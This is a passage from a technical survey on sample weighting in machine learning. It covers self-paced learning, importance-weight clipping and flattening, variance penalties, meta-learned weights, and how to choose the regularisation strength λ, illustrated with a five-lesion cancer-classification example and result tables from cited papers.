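Σ v_i ℓ_i(θ) − u Σ v_i + R(θ),

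where R(θ) is an ordinary penalty on the parameters and u sets the size of the reward. For a fixed θ, example i contributes v_i(ℓ_i − u). If its loss is below u, the contribution is lowest at v_i = 1, and if its loss is above u, at v_i = 0. Intermediate weights are never better.

The value of u determines which misclassified examples training excludes. With the logistic loss, u = 0.69 excludes exactly the misclassified examples, so the weighted training error is zero for any classifier that gets at least one example right. Setting u = 2.13 excludes only examples with a signed score below −2.

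The algorithm sets the weights by comparing each loss with u, retrains the classifier on the examples with weight 1, then raises u and repeats. For the five lesions, let R(θ) = θ²/2 and start at θ = 0.36, the solution when all five have weight 1. Round 1 uses u = 0.5, and round 2 raises it to 0.65, a 30% increase that matches the rate in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

| Lesion | Loss at the start, θ = 0.36 | After round 1, θ = 0.74 | After round 2, θ = 0.83 |
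|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| D and E, each | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.19 |

In round 1 only A and B have losses below 0.5, so the classifier trains on those two. That lowers C's loss enough for C to join in round 2. The losses of D and E rise because training no longer moves the classifier's predictions towards their labels.

It is right to ignore D, which is mislabelled, but a mistake to ignore E, a confirmed cancer of a kind the classifier misses. D and E have the same loss at every step, so no value of u keeps one and discards the other. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) notes the same ambiguity in self-paced learning.

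Three more increases of 30% raise u to 1.43. D and E then return at the same time, and θ goes back to its starting value of 0.36. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes this as the normal course of the method, with the threshold rising until every example counts. When the loss and R(θ) are convex, as they are here, leaving examples out and later restoring them does not change the final θ. Keeping wrong labels out means stopping the increases in u early, which also keeps out the rare valid cases.

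Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) show in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* that, at a fixed u, the method minimises a capped loss. With the best weights substituted into the objective, each example contributes min(ℓ_i, u), apart from a constant. The loss is flat above u, so an extreme outlier has no more influence than an example just over u. Meng and colleagues also prove that the alternating steps never increase the total capped loss. They describe a softer rule that gives an example a weight of 1 − ℓ_i/u when its loss is below u. With the losses after round 1 and u = 0.65, this rule gives A a weight of 0.69 and C a weight of 0.19.

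A capped loss is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. If the algorithm starts at θ = −0.5 in the five-lesion example, with the same two thresholds, D and E have the low losses. The algorithm keeps them, discards the other three and settles at θ = −0.67.

Kumar and colleagues designed self-paced learning for problems that already have many local minima, and their results are mostly about escaping bad ones. In one task, finding which nouns in a document refer to the same thing, self-paced learning reached a clearly better value of the training objective in 11 of 40 settings and a clearly worse one in one. In another, classifying DNA sequences by whether they bind to a given protein, the test error hardly changed for four of the five proteins. For the fifth it fell from 35.4% to 30.8%, because the standard algorithm had got stuck in a bad local minimum. These experiments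 don't test whether the method can handle wrong labels or a shift in the population.

### A bound that holds for many weightings at once

Self-paced learning has no target population in its objective, whereas Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) start from one in *Best-Effort Adaptation*. They assume a small labelled sample from the target and a much larger one from a different source, and ask how to weight all the examples together.

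Bounds like that of Cortes and colleagues hold for weights fixed in advance, so they don't cover weights that training chooses after seeing the losses. A bound for every possible weighting would be useless, because there are as many free weights as examples. Awasthi and colleagues therefore choose reference weights p in advance and cover only weightings q near them. Let s = Σ|q_i − p_i| be the distance between the two. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h and every q with 0 < s < 1 satisfy

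L(h) ≤ Σ q_i ℓ_i(h) + q̄Δ + dis(q, p) + 2R_q + 6s + (‖q‖₂ + 2s)·c,

where c = √(ln log₂(2/(1 − s))) + √(ln(2/δ)/2). The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- Σ q_i ℓ_i(h) is the weighted training loss.
- q̄ is the total weight on source examples, and Δ is the largest amount by which any classifier's target loss exceeds its source loss. Their product is the price of relying on the wrong population.
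- dis(q, p) compares the training losses under q and under p, for the classifier where the difference is largest.
- R_q is the Rademacher complexity of the class when the examples have weights q.
- 6s and 2s are the cost of choosing the weights after seeing the data.
- ‖q‖₂ is the square root of Σ q_i². If the weights add up to 1, it equals one over the square root of the effective sample size.

Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any fixed weights that sum to 1, some classifier has a target loss of at least its weighted training loss plus q̄Δ, minus sampling terms. More data therefore can't remove the extra loss caused by a source that differs from the target.

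The theorem shows which quantities matter but not how much each should count, and its bound is too loose to be used alone for choosing weights. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, moving a distance s from the reference weights can lower the first four terms by at most 5s in total. The move can't lower the last term, and it adds 6s to the bound. The right-hand side is therefore always smallest at the reference weights, whatever the data.

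### The training objective and its penalties

Awasthi and colleagues replace the constants with adjustable ones and minimise, over θ and q together,

Σ q_i(ℓ_i + Δ_i) + dis(q, p) + λ_∞·max(q_i)·‖θ‖² + λ₁s + λ₂ Σ q_i².

Here Δ_i is Δ for a source example and zero for a target example, so every source example carries an extra penalty. The λ_∞ term is the usual squared penalty on the parameters, multiplied by the largest weight, so the model has to be simpler when a single example has a large weight. The experiments omit dis(q, p), since a larger λ₁ can take its place.

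The λ₁ term works much like the threshold in self-paced learning. Without the λ₂ and λ_∞ terms, and with no constraint on the total weight, each unit of weight removed from example i takes ℓ_i + Δ_i off the objective and adds λ₁. An example therefore keeps its reference weight if ℓ_i + Δ_i is below λ₁ and loses all of it otherwise. This rule would again keep both D and E or drop both, unless their reference weights or surcharges already differed.

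The choice of reference matters for the same reason. Awasthi and colleagues suggest a reference with equal weights on the target examples and none on the source examples. But if the weights needn't reach a fixed total, no source example can gain any weight, because every term in the objective either rises with that example's weight or stays the same. In *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees*, Bassily, Cortes and colleagues (2023) instead spread a share α of the reference weight evenly over the source examples and the rest over the target examples. They suggest choosing α according to how different the two populations appear to be.

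The λ₂ term penalises a small effective sample size. When the weights add up to 1, the effective sample size is 1/Σ q_i², so it falls as Σ q_i² rises. The table shows the weights that minimise Σ q_i ℓ_i + λ₂ Σ q_i² for the five lesions at θ = 0.36.

| λ₂ | A and B, each | C | D and E, each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 3.8 |
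| 10 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 5.0 |

A strong penalty stops the collapse by making the weights nearly equal, which is an improvement only if equal weights are close to the right ones.

### Experiments with best-effort adaptation

Awasthi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 source examples. Of these, 10% had the same input and the label +1, and the rest followed nearly the same linear rule as the target. Training on the source alone did badly, as did giving all source examples the same reduced weight. The new method put most of its weight on the clean examples and did about equally well however few target examples it had. Training on the target alone caught up as the target sample grew.

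This was an easy case, because the bad examples were all alike and contradicted the target data. The second set of experiments used real data. A network trained on six classes of CIFAR10 photographs and then on the other four, and a small BERT model did the same kind of transfer on online comments. The table gives the performance in per cent after retraining either the last layer alone or the full model. GapBoost is an earlier method that fixes its weights before the classifier is chosen.

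| Task | Target data only | GapBoost | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, last layer | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Photographs, full model | 90.2 | 90.8 | 92.3 |
| Comments, last layer | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Comments, full model | 65.8 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

The method gains between 1.0 and 2.7 points over training on target data alone. The comparison doesn't include a run that mixes source and target examples at a fixed ratio, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from how the method weights the examples. Awasthi and colleagues also tuned all the penalties on labelled target data, which many applications don't have.

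### Penalising the variance of the loss

Another approach leaves the weights alone and penalises classifiers whose loss is hard to estimate. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, minimise

L_S(h) + λ√(V(h)/n),

where V(h) is the sample variance of the loss over the training examples. They ask why anyone should reject the more variable of two classifiers with the same training loss, given that its true loss may be lower as easily as higher. Selection is the reason. ERM looks for the lowest training loss, and a variable loss is more likely to be very low by luck.

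Their illustration has two candidates, one with a loss of exactly 1/2 on every example and one with a loss of 0 or 1 at random, averaging slightly above 1/2. If that average is 0.55 and there are 100 examples, ERM picks the second candidate about 13% of the time. With λ = 2.5, the penalised rule picks it less than once in 1,000 samples. In this example, the penalised rule's excess loss shrinks like 1/n, while ERM's can't shrink faster than 1/√n.

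Maurer and Pontil call the example very artificial. In a simulation with 500 candidates, the penalty consistently helped, but the gain was small compared with the loss of the best candidate. They also point out that the penalty does worse than ERM if the better classifiers have more variable losses.

When all examples have equal weight, the penalty does not change how classifiers rank by error rate. A classifier with error e has variance e(1 − e), which rises with e up to 50%, so the classifier with the lower error also has the lower penalty. With importance weights, the penalty can affect the ranking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples come from a rare group with weight 10 and the rest have weight 0.53. One classifier is wrong on 10 rare examples and another on 190 common ones. Both have a weighted error of 10%, but their standard errors are 3.1 and 0.7 percentage points. With λ = 1 the penalised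 totals are 13.1% and 10.7%, so the rule selects the second classifier, which makes no mistakes on the rare group.

The variance penalty often makes a convex training problem non-convex. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) replace the penalty with a convex substitute based on distributionally robust optimisation, which group DRO also uses. They report lower test error than ERM on several classification problems.

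A variance penalty amounts to choosing the weights that make the loss as *large* as possible, within a small distance of equal weights. For the five lesions at θ = 0.36, the average loss is 0.64. Among weights that add up to 1 and satisfy Σ(q_i − 1/5)² ≤ 0.04, the worst ones give D and E 0.30 each, C 0.19, and A and B 0.10 each. The weighted loss is then 0.73, which is the average plus 0.2 times the square root of the losses' summed squared deviations from that average. Self-paced learning ignores D and E, which this method weights most heavily, and each method handles only one of the two correctly.

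### When the classifier sets its own weights

In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) study a problem in which weights can collapse even though nobody tries to learn them. An old system chose a label for each case at random, with known probabilities, and recorded the loss for that label only. To estimate the loss of a new classifier, they multiply each recorded loss by an importance weight, which is the new classifier's probability of choosing the recorded label divided by the old system's.

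The new classifier determines the weights. If losses are zero or more, a classifier that never chooses any of the recorded labels has weight zero on every example. Its estimated loss is then zero, the lowest possible, and its variance is also zero, so a variance penalty can't prevent this. Swaminathan and Joachims instead shift the losses to lie between −1 and 0, which makes an estimate of zero the worst possible.

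They then cap every weight at M and add the variance penalty. They compare training with and without the penalty, using the cap in both, on four datasets where each case can have several labels. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test case for the optimiser that uses all the data at each step.

| Dataset | Old system | Cap only | Cap and variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 |
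| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

The penalty helped on all four, but the gain was large only on TMC. A penalty that is too strong brings the collapse back, because a classifier that avoids the data has zero variance and a total of zero. A cap that is too low is also harmful. If it cuts every weight to M, all classifiers get the same estimate and training has no basis for choosing between them.

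### Flattening and clipping importance weights

Capping, usually called clipping, is one of several ways to make importance weights less extreme. Kimura and Hino describe two others. Flattening raises each weight to a power a between 0 and 1, where a = 1 keeps the weights and a = 0 makes them equal. Relative weights replace the ratio p_target/p_train with

p_target / ((1 − a)·p_train + a·p_target),

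which can never exceed 1/a. Both make the weighted loss less noisy at the price of bias.

In the earlier example, 950 common cases have weight 1 and 50 rare cases have weight 19. The classifier is wrong on 2% of the common cases and 18% of the rare ones, and its target error is 10%. The table gives rare weights relative to a common weight of 1.

| Weights | Rare weight | Rare share of total | Effective sample size | Expected weighted error | Standard error, in points |
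|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 50% | 190 | 10.0% | 2.7 |
| Relative, a = 0.1 | 9.5 | 33% | 371 | 7.3% | 1.8 |
| Clipped at 5 | 5 | 21% | 655 | 5.3% | 1.2 |
| Flattened, a = 0.5 | 4.4 | 19% | 718 | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| Equal | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 2.8% | 0.5 |

Taking the square root of the weights almost quadruples the effective sample size and cuts the standard error by more than half, but it adds a bias of 5 points. The flattened estimate has a lower mean squared error only with fewer than about 250 examples in the same proportions. The bias would vanish if the classifier were equally good on both groups, but then there would be little reason to weight them.

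The main objection to penalties on weights is that they can undo the correction the weights were there to make. Suppose a second classifier is wrong on 7% of both groups. Under the unchanged weights, it correctly ranks ahead of the first, with an error of 7% against 10%. After flattening, the first appears better, with an error of 5%. The penalty has reduced sampling error but added weighting error, so more data would only make the wrong choice more certain.

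The case for flattening is even weaker in a network that fits every training example. Wang and colleagues got better results in such networks when they did the opposite and raised the importance weights to powers above 1, as long as the loss had a polynomial tail.

A penalty that pulls towards reference weights has the same weakness if the reference is wrong. Equal weights are also a reference, and using them assumes that the training population is the target. Anyone who uses the λ₂ term makes this assumption, even if they only want a larger effective sample.

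### Learning weights from validation data

Many recent methods, like that of Ren and colleagues, avoid the collapse by choosing training weights so that a model trained with them has a low *unweighted* loss on a separate validation set. Giving all the weight to easy examples then helps only if the model can learn from them what it needs to do well on the validation set.

*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) works through one step of this process. Let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss, S the sum of the weights and ḡ the weighted average of the gradients. The model takes a step of size η against ḡ. If γ is the gradient of the validation loss after that step, the chain rule gives the effect of a small increase in w_i on the validation loss as

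−(η/S)·γ·(g_i − ḡ).

An example therefore gains weight if its gradient agrees with the validation gradient more than the average does. The factor 1/S weakens the signal for each example as the batch grows. Once the model fits an example closely, g_i is nearly zero, so the validation loss contains little information about that example's weight.

A clean validation set doesn't automatically separate wrong labels from rare cases. In the five-lesion example, D and E have the same gradient at every θ, so both lose weight if the validation set contains only typical lesions, and both gain weight if it consists mostly of cancers like E. Telling them apart requires a model rich enough to give them different gradients and a validation set that includes the rare kind of lesion.

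Several of these methods also restrict the weights directly. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) keeps every weight between 0 and 1. *MetaOPD* (2026) trains a small language model on its own answers with guidance from a larger one, and learns a weight for each token. The network that sets these weights minimises the validation loss plus a penalty on the weights, so such a penalty may still be useful when validation data are available.

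*Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a small balanced validation set to decide, for each example, how much a model should learn from the recorded label and how much from a larger model's answer. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) keeps the language model fixed while updating the sample weights, to prevent validation data from leaking into the model. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) aims for a network that can also score examples it has never seen, and argues that the obvious loss for training it is problematic. *LiLAW* describes a method that uses hard training examples instead of a clean validation set, but has to train three networks.

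In *FOSSIL*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare several weighting methods on artificial two-class data with 3,000 examples. Their own rule multiplies a class weight by exp(−d/T), where d measures an example's difficulty from 0 to 1 and T changes during training. Further factors reduce the weight of artificially altered examples and of all examples early in training. Meta-Weight-Net uses validation data to learn a function from an example's loss to its weight. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) at three levels of imbalance.

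| Method | 4:1 | 9:1 | 19:1 | Rare cases found at 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87% | 81% | 71% | 44% |
| Fixed weights | 86% | 77% | 65% | 31% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 87% | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| FOSSIL | 88% | 83% | 73% | 49% |

Learned weights did no better than ERM here, and FOSSIL's lead of one or two points in balanced accuracy is smaller than the typical variation between runs, which was about three points. The result for fixed weights is odd, because putting more weight on a rare class normally makes a classifier find more cases of that class, not fewer. That baseline may have been poorly set up.

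The theory behind FOSSIL also contains an error. Cha and colleagues state that the weight of hard examples rises as T falls, but their formula lowers it. For d = 0.5, the factor exp(−d/T) drops from 0.61 at T = 1 to 0.37 at T = 0.5. A schedule that lowers T would therefore push hard examples out of training, including the rare valid ones.

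## Choosing the regularisation parameter

The best value of λ depends on the noise in the labels, the amount of data and how uneven the weights are. A model with a single parameter θ shows how. Suppose every label y_i equals a true value θ₀ plus noise with variance σ², the weights q_i add up to 1, and training minimises

Σ ½ q_i (θ − y_i)² + (μ/2)θ²,

where μ = 2λ as before. The solution is the weighted average of the labels divided by 1 + μ. The division pulls the estimate towards zero, which introduces bias but also scales down the noise. If n_eff is the effective sample size, the expected squared error is

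(μ²θ₀² + σ²/n_eff) / (1 + μ)²,

which is lowest at μ = σ²/(n_eff·θ₀²).

Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the best penalty. If uneven weights cut the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190, the best penalty is 5.3 times as strong. The formula has no term for weighting error, so it assumes the weights are correct.

### Signs of too little and too much regularisation

When λ is too small, the training loss is close to zero and the validation loss is much higher, because the model has fitted the noise, including any wrong labels. The weights also have little effect on a flexible model, so a useful test is to retrain it with equal weights at the same λ. If its predictions on held-out examples hardly change, the penalty may be too weak for the weights to matter, or the classes may be so well separated that no sensible weighting would change the predictions.

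When λ is too large, the training and validation losses are both high and close together, and most predicted probabilities are near 50%. The model misses real structure, and as λ grows it misclassifies low-weight examples first. These mistakes barely affect the weighted training error, so it helps to calculate the training error separately for low-weight and high-weight examples. A high training error on low-weight examples is a bad sign if their labels are right, but it may be what the penalty should produce if the weights are low because the labels are doubtful.

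### How the scale of the weights changes λ

Multiplying every weight by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c, unless the software divides the loss by the total weight. The table shows how much this can matter for class balancing on SLICE-3D, with λ set to 0.001 throughout. The third column gives the λ that would have the same effect if the loss were divided by the total weight, and the last column gives the resulting upper limit on the length of θ.

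| Loss | Weights of a cancer and a benign lesion | Equivalent λ | Limit on length of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by total weight | any with this ratio | 0.001 | 26 |
| Divided by number of examples | 1,020 and 1 | 0.0005 | 37 |
| Divided by number of examples | 1/393 and 1/400,666 | 200 | 0.06 |
| Summed | 1,020 and 1 | 0.000000001 | 24,000 |

All four rows give the two classes equal total weight, but the strength of the penalty differs by a factor of more than 100 billion. In the third row, a linear classifier without an intercept can only predict probabilities between 48.5% and 51.5% for inputs of length 1. In the last row, the penalty has almost no effect. With a summed loss, the penalty also weakens as the dataset grows, since doubling the number of examples has the same effect as halving λ.

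Small random batches cause a different problem if training divides each batch's loss by that batch's own total weight. Only about 6% of batches of 64 SLICE-3D images contain a cancer. In those batches the cancer has at least 94% of the weight, but the other batches contain only benign lesions, so cancers have about 6% of the total influence on training instead of the intended 50%. Dividing every batch's loss by the same constant avoids this.

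Tuning the sample weights can also change the strength of the penalty unnoticed. In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) study training on a target sample combined with a source sample from another population. They note that giving the target sample a total weight of 1 and the source sample a total weight of q is equivalent to using normalised weights and dividing λ by 1 + q. Raising q from 1 to 19 therefore makes the penalty ten times weaker. If the classifier improves, the cause may be the weaker penalty rather than the extra weight on the source sample.

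### Weight decay in AdamW

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so multiplying the whole objective by 1,000 leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. If the penalty is part of the objective, Adam divides its gradient by the same estimate, so multiplying only the sample weights by c still amounts to dividing λ by c.

AdamW, a common variant for training neural networks, leaves the penalty out of the objective. At each step it takes an ordinary Adam step on the loss and separately shrinks every parameter by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. Multiplying all the sample weights by c changes neither the Adam step nor the shrinkage, except through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratios between the weights still matter. In plain gradient descent, separate shrinkage is equivalent to a squared penalty, so the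 scale of the weights matters as before.

A given λ also has a different effect in AdamW. An Adam step typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate η, while the shrinkage reduces it by ηλ times its size. The two balance when the parameter's size is about 1/λ, however small the loss has become. In the earlier two-point example with a weight of 256, λ = 0.1 stops the slope at about 10 and leaves the boundary at −0.28.

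The shrinkage takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have much effect. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs if the dataset fills 100 batches. A λ that suits one pass through a large dataset may therefore be wrong for many passes through a small one.

### Validation that matches the target population

The usual way to choose λ is to train with several values, often spaced by factors of three or ten, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. That error has to estimate performance on the target population, so the held-out examples need importance weights if they come from the training population rather than the target.

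The validation weights need not equal the training weights. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, an interpolating classifier did best when the training weight of a rare example was the cube of the imbalance ratio. The validation error should still weight rare examples by the ratio itself, because this error measures how often the classifier will be wrong, whatever weights were used to train it. If one kind of mistake is worse than another, the validation loss can include a separate factor for that.

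When target labels are too scarce to hold any out, importance-weighted cross-validation can use the training data instead. The method, described in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007), splits the training set into k parts. For each candidate setting, it trains k times, leaving out a different part each time, and multiplies every loss on the left-out part by its importance weight. It then chooses the setting with the lowest average weighted loss.

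They prove that this estimate is almost unbiased. If each part contains a single example, the classifier trained on the other n − 1 examples doesn't depend on the one left out. The weights cancel the training density, so the expected weighted loss on that example equals the classifier's expected loss on the target population. The average over all n examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk after training on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss, model or training method, including the error rate of a neural network. It assumes that the true weights are known and that only the mix of inputs differs between the populations.

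In one experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve using 150 noisy examples with inputs centred on 1, while the target inputs were centred on 2. They had to choose the power used to flatten the importance weights, rather than λ. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing it by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for weighted cross-validation. Using the test data to pick the best power would have given 0.069. Ordinary cross-validation did badly because it measured the fit mostly where the target has few cases.

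### Why uneven weights make validation noisy

Suppose a validation set has 950 examples of weight 1 and 50 of weight 19. One mistake in the rare group adds one percentage point to the weighted error, as much as 19 mistakes in the common group. A single rare example may therefore determine which value of λ is chosen.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, show that the variance of the weighted loss on one training example exceeds that of the ordinary loss on one target example by

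E[ℓ²(w − 1)],

where the average is over the target population. The excess is greatest if the examples with large weights also have large losses, as they often do.

To reduce the noise, they use the fact that importance weights average 1 over the training population. If the weights in a validation set average more than 1, the weighted loss is probably too high, so they subtract a multiple of the difference, a method called control variates. Dividing the weighted loss by the total weight makes a similar correction, with the loss itself as the multiple.

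Kouw and colleagues tested the adjustment on artificial data with 50 training examples, choosing among 200 values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000,000. The adjustment made almost no difference on average over 100,000 repetitions. But in the 10% of datasets with the most uneven weights, the ordinary weighted method gave much worse values of λ, while the adjusted one did not. The weights came from fitting normal distributions, which suited the data because the inputs were normally distributed.

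Very small validation sets can also give estimates that are right on average but misleading in most cases. In *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, Kouw and Loog (2018) drew 10,000 sets of each of several sizes from a population slightly narrower than the target. With two examples per set, about two thirds of the sets gave a loss below the average, and the rest gave one far too high. The chosen setting was then usually too high. At 32 examples the effect had almost disappeared, though they expect that problems with more dimensions need more data. Their setting was a number added to the model's one coefficient rather than a penalty that shrinks it, so the experiment doesn't show whether λ would be too strong or too weak.

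### Worst-group validation

Another option, which Sagawa and colleagues used, is to calculate the validation error separately for each group and choose the λ that gives the lowest worst-group error. This requires group labels for the validation data but no importance weights.

If the target's mix of groups is known, worst-group validation can choose the wrong classifier. It always picks the earlier classifier Q over P, but P has the lower overall error if the low-weight group makes up less than 2.6% of the target. Q may still be the better choice if mistakes on that group are especially harmful.

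The size of the smallest group also limits the precision of its accuracy estimate. With 50 validation examples in that group and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If seven values of λ all had this true accuracy and their estimates were independent, the best one would look almost 7 points better than it is, on average. The effect is usually smaller because the estimates share the same examples, but an unbiased final estimate still requires a separate test set.

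If the validation labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels, none of these methods can detect the errors, and validation favours a λ whose classifier reproduces them.

### Tuning λ and the weights together

The weight ratio needed to change a prediction depends on λ. In the weighted ridge example with two orthonormal inputs, the new input was closer to the light example and got its label unless the penalty was strong enough. The heavy example prevails only if its weight exceeds that of the light one by a factor of

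- 334 at μ = 0.001,
- 34 at μ = 0.01,
- 4 at μ = 0.1, and
- 1.5 at μ = 1.

If someone chooses the weights at μ = 0.001 and then raises μ to 0.1 to reduce overfitting, the same weights have a far stronger effect. Changing the weights also changes the effective sample size, which changes the best value of μ. Tuning the weights and μ one after the other can therefore miss the best combination.

It is safer to rescale the weights to average 1 and then compare combinations of λ and weight strength. The strength can be set by the power used in flattening or by the similar parameter in relative weights, although Kimura and Hino list the need to tune that parameter as a drawback.

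Trying more combinations adds little to the risk of choosing one that did well by luck. With an effective validation sample of 190, the finite-class formula gives an ε of 13 percentage points for 10 combinations and 15 points for 100.

### What theory says about the best λ

For weighted SVMs, Chen and Feng prove a bound that shows how λ should respond to uneven weights. They give the n target examples a total weight of α and the m source examples the remaining 1 − α. The classifier is an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. The bound depends on

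N = min{ n/α, m/(1 − α) },

which is one over the largest single weight. It is never greater than the effective sample size.

If the inputs are bounded and the kernel width is fixed, λ appears in two terms of the bound. One is proportional to λ and accounts for the structure that a penalised model misses. The other accounts for sampling error and falls as λ or N rises. Without any assumption about how ambiguous the labels are, the sum of the two terms is smallest when λ is proportional to 1/√N, so λ doubles if uneven weights reduce N to a quarter. If ambiguous cases are rare, λ should fall faster as N grows, so noisier labels need a stronger penalty in large samples. In the single-parameter model, the best penalty also falls as N grows and rises with label noise, but at a different rate.

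This bound applies to the weighted mixture of the two populations, and a separate step converts it into a bound for the target. Suppose n = 50 and m = 1,000, and the source labels favour the wrong class half as strongly as the target labels favour the right one. Raising the source share from one third to one half increases N from 75 to 100, but each unit of excess loss on the mixture can then mean four units of excess loss on the target instead of two. Above a share of two thirds, the wrong label is the more likely one everywhere in the mixture. Changing λ can reduce the excess loss on the mixture but doesn't affect this conversion, so it can't correct a bad choice of weights.

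Chen and Feng also give a method, with a guarantee, for choosing the source weight from data, but it keeps λ and the kernel width fixed. They state that their theorem does not cover choosing all three together. Their experiments use λ = 0.0003 throughout, so they don't show how the best λ changes with the weights. The experiments do show that validating on target data is useful. When the source boundary was rotated by 135 degrees, cross-validation on 50 target examples rejected the source data in all 100 runs.

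Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derives exact test errors for weighted linear models with a squared penalty. The inputs are normally distributed, and the weight of an example depends on its distance from a reference boundary, a measure of its difficulty. The number of parameters and the number of examples both grow, with a fixed ratio φ between them. Under squared loss, an example of weight q acts as though its weight were

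q / (1 + φmq), where m solves 1/m = μ + average of q/(1 + φmq).

On average, the trained parameters are those that unlimited data would give with these effective weights. The denominator grows with q, so heavy examples lose a larger fraction of their weight than light ones. A stronger penalty makes m smaller and brings the effective weights closer to the nominal ones. The table uses the formula to calculate the effective ratio for a training set in which the hardest 5% of examples have 19 times the weight of the others and the weights average 1.

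| Penalty μ | 100 examples per parameter | 2 examples per parameter | 1 example per 2 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 17 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 18 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 13 | 7.2 |

With plenty of data, the weights keep almost their full effect even without a penalty. They lose it completely as the penalty approaches zero if the model has more parameters than examples, as in the results on interpolation. In the middle column, the weights lose most of their effect even though the model can't fit every example.

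The labels do not appear in the equation for m, so label noise leaves the effective weights unchanged. It can still change which λ gives the lowest test error, but Dohmatob does not work out that value. His results on which examples to keep are for a penalty that shrinks to zero. With clean labels, a correct measure of difficulty and far more examples than parameters, it is best to keep only about two examples per parameter, all close to the boundary. The error then falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In regression, when the labels come from a source that follows a partly wrong rule, keeping a small share of the easiest examples can be best. Putting more weight on hard examples is therefore risky if the labels may be systematically wrong, whatever the penalty.

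### Setting λ for a desired weighting

Byrd and Lipton found it perplexing that the effect of importance weights depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty. They asked whether there is a principled way to choose that strength when someone wants a particular weighting.

For the linear model with squared loss, Dohmatob's formula shows that a desired effective weighting doesn't determine λ. Suppose there are two examples per parameter and the hard examples should have 10 times the effective weight of the others. Nominal weights of 19 to 1 achieve this at μ = 4.3, and nominal weights of 62 to 1 achieve it at μ = 1. One can therefore choose λ for a low target error and adjust the nominal weights to match, without accepting an overly strong penalty just to give the weights an effect.

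The formula could serve as a starting point for retraining the last layer of a network, although real features are rarely normally distributed. It doesn't apply to a deep network trained as a whole, where the features change during training. Chen and Feng's bound doesn't cover such networks either. For these networks, λ and the weights still have to be chosen by validation on data that represent the target population.
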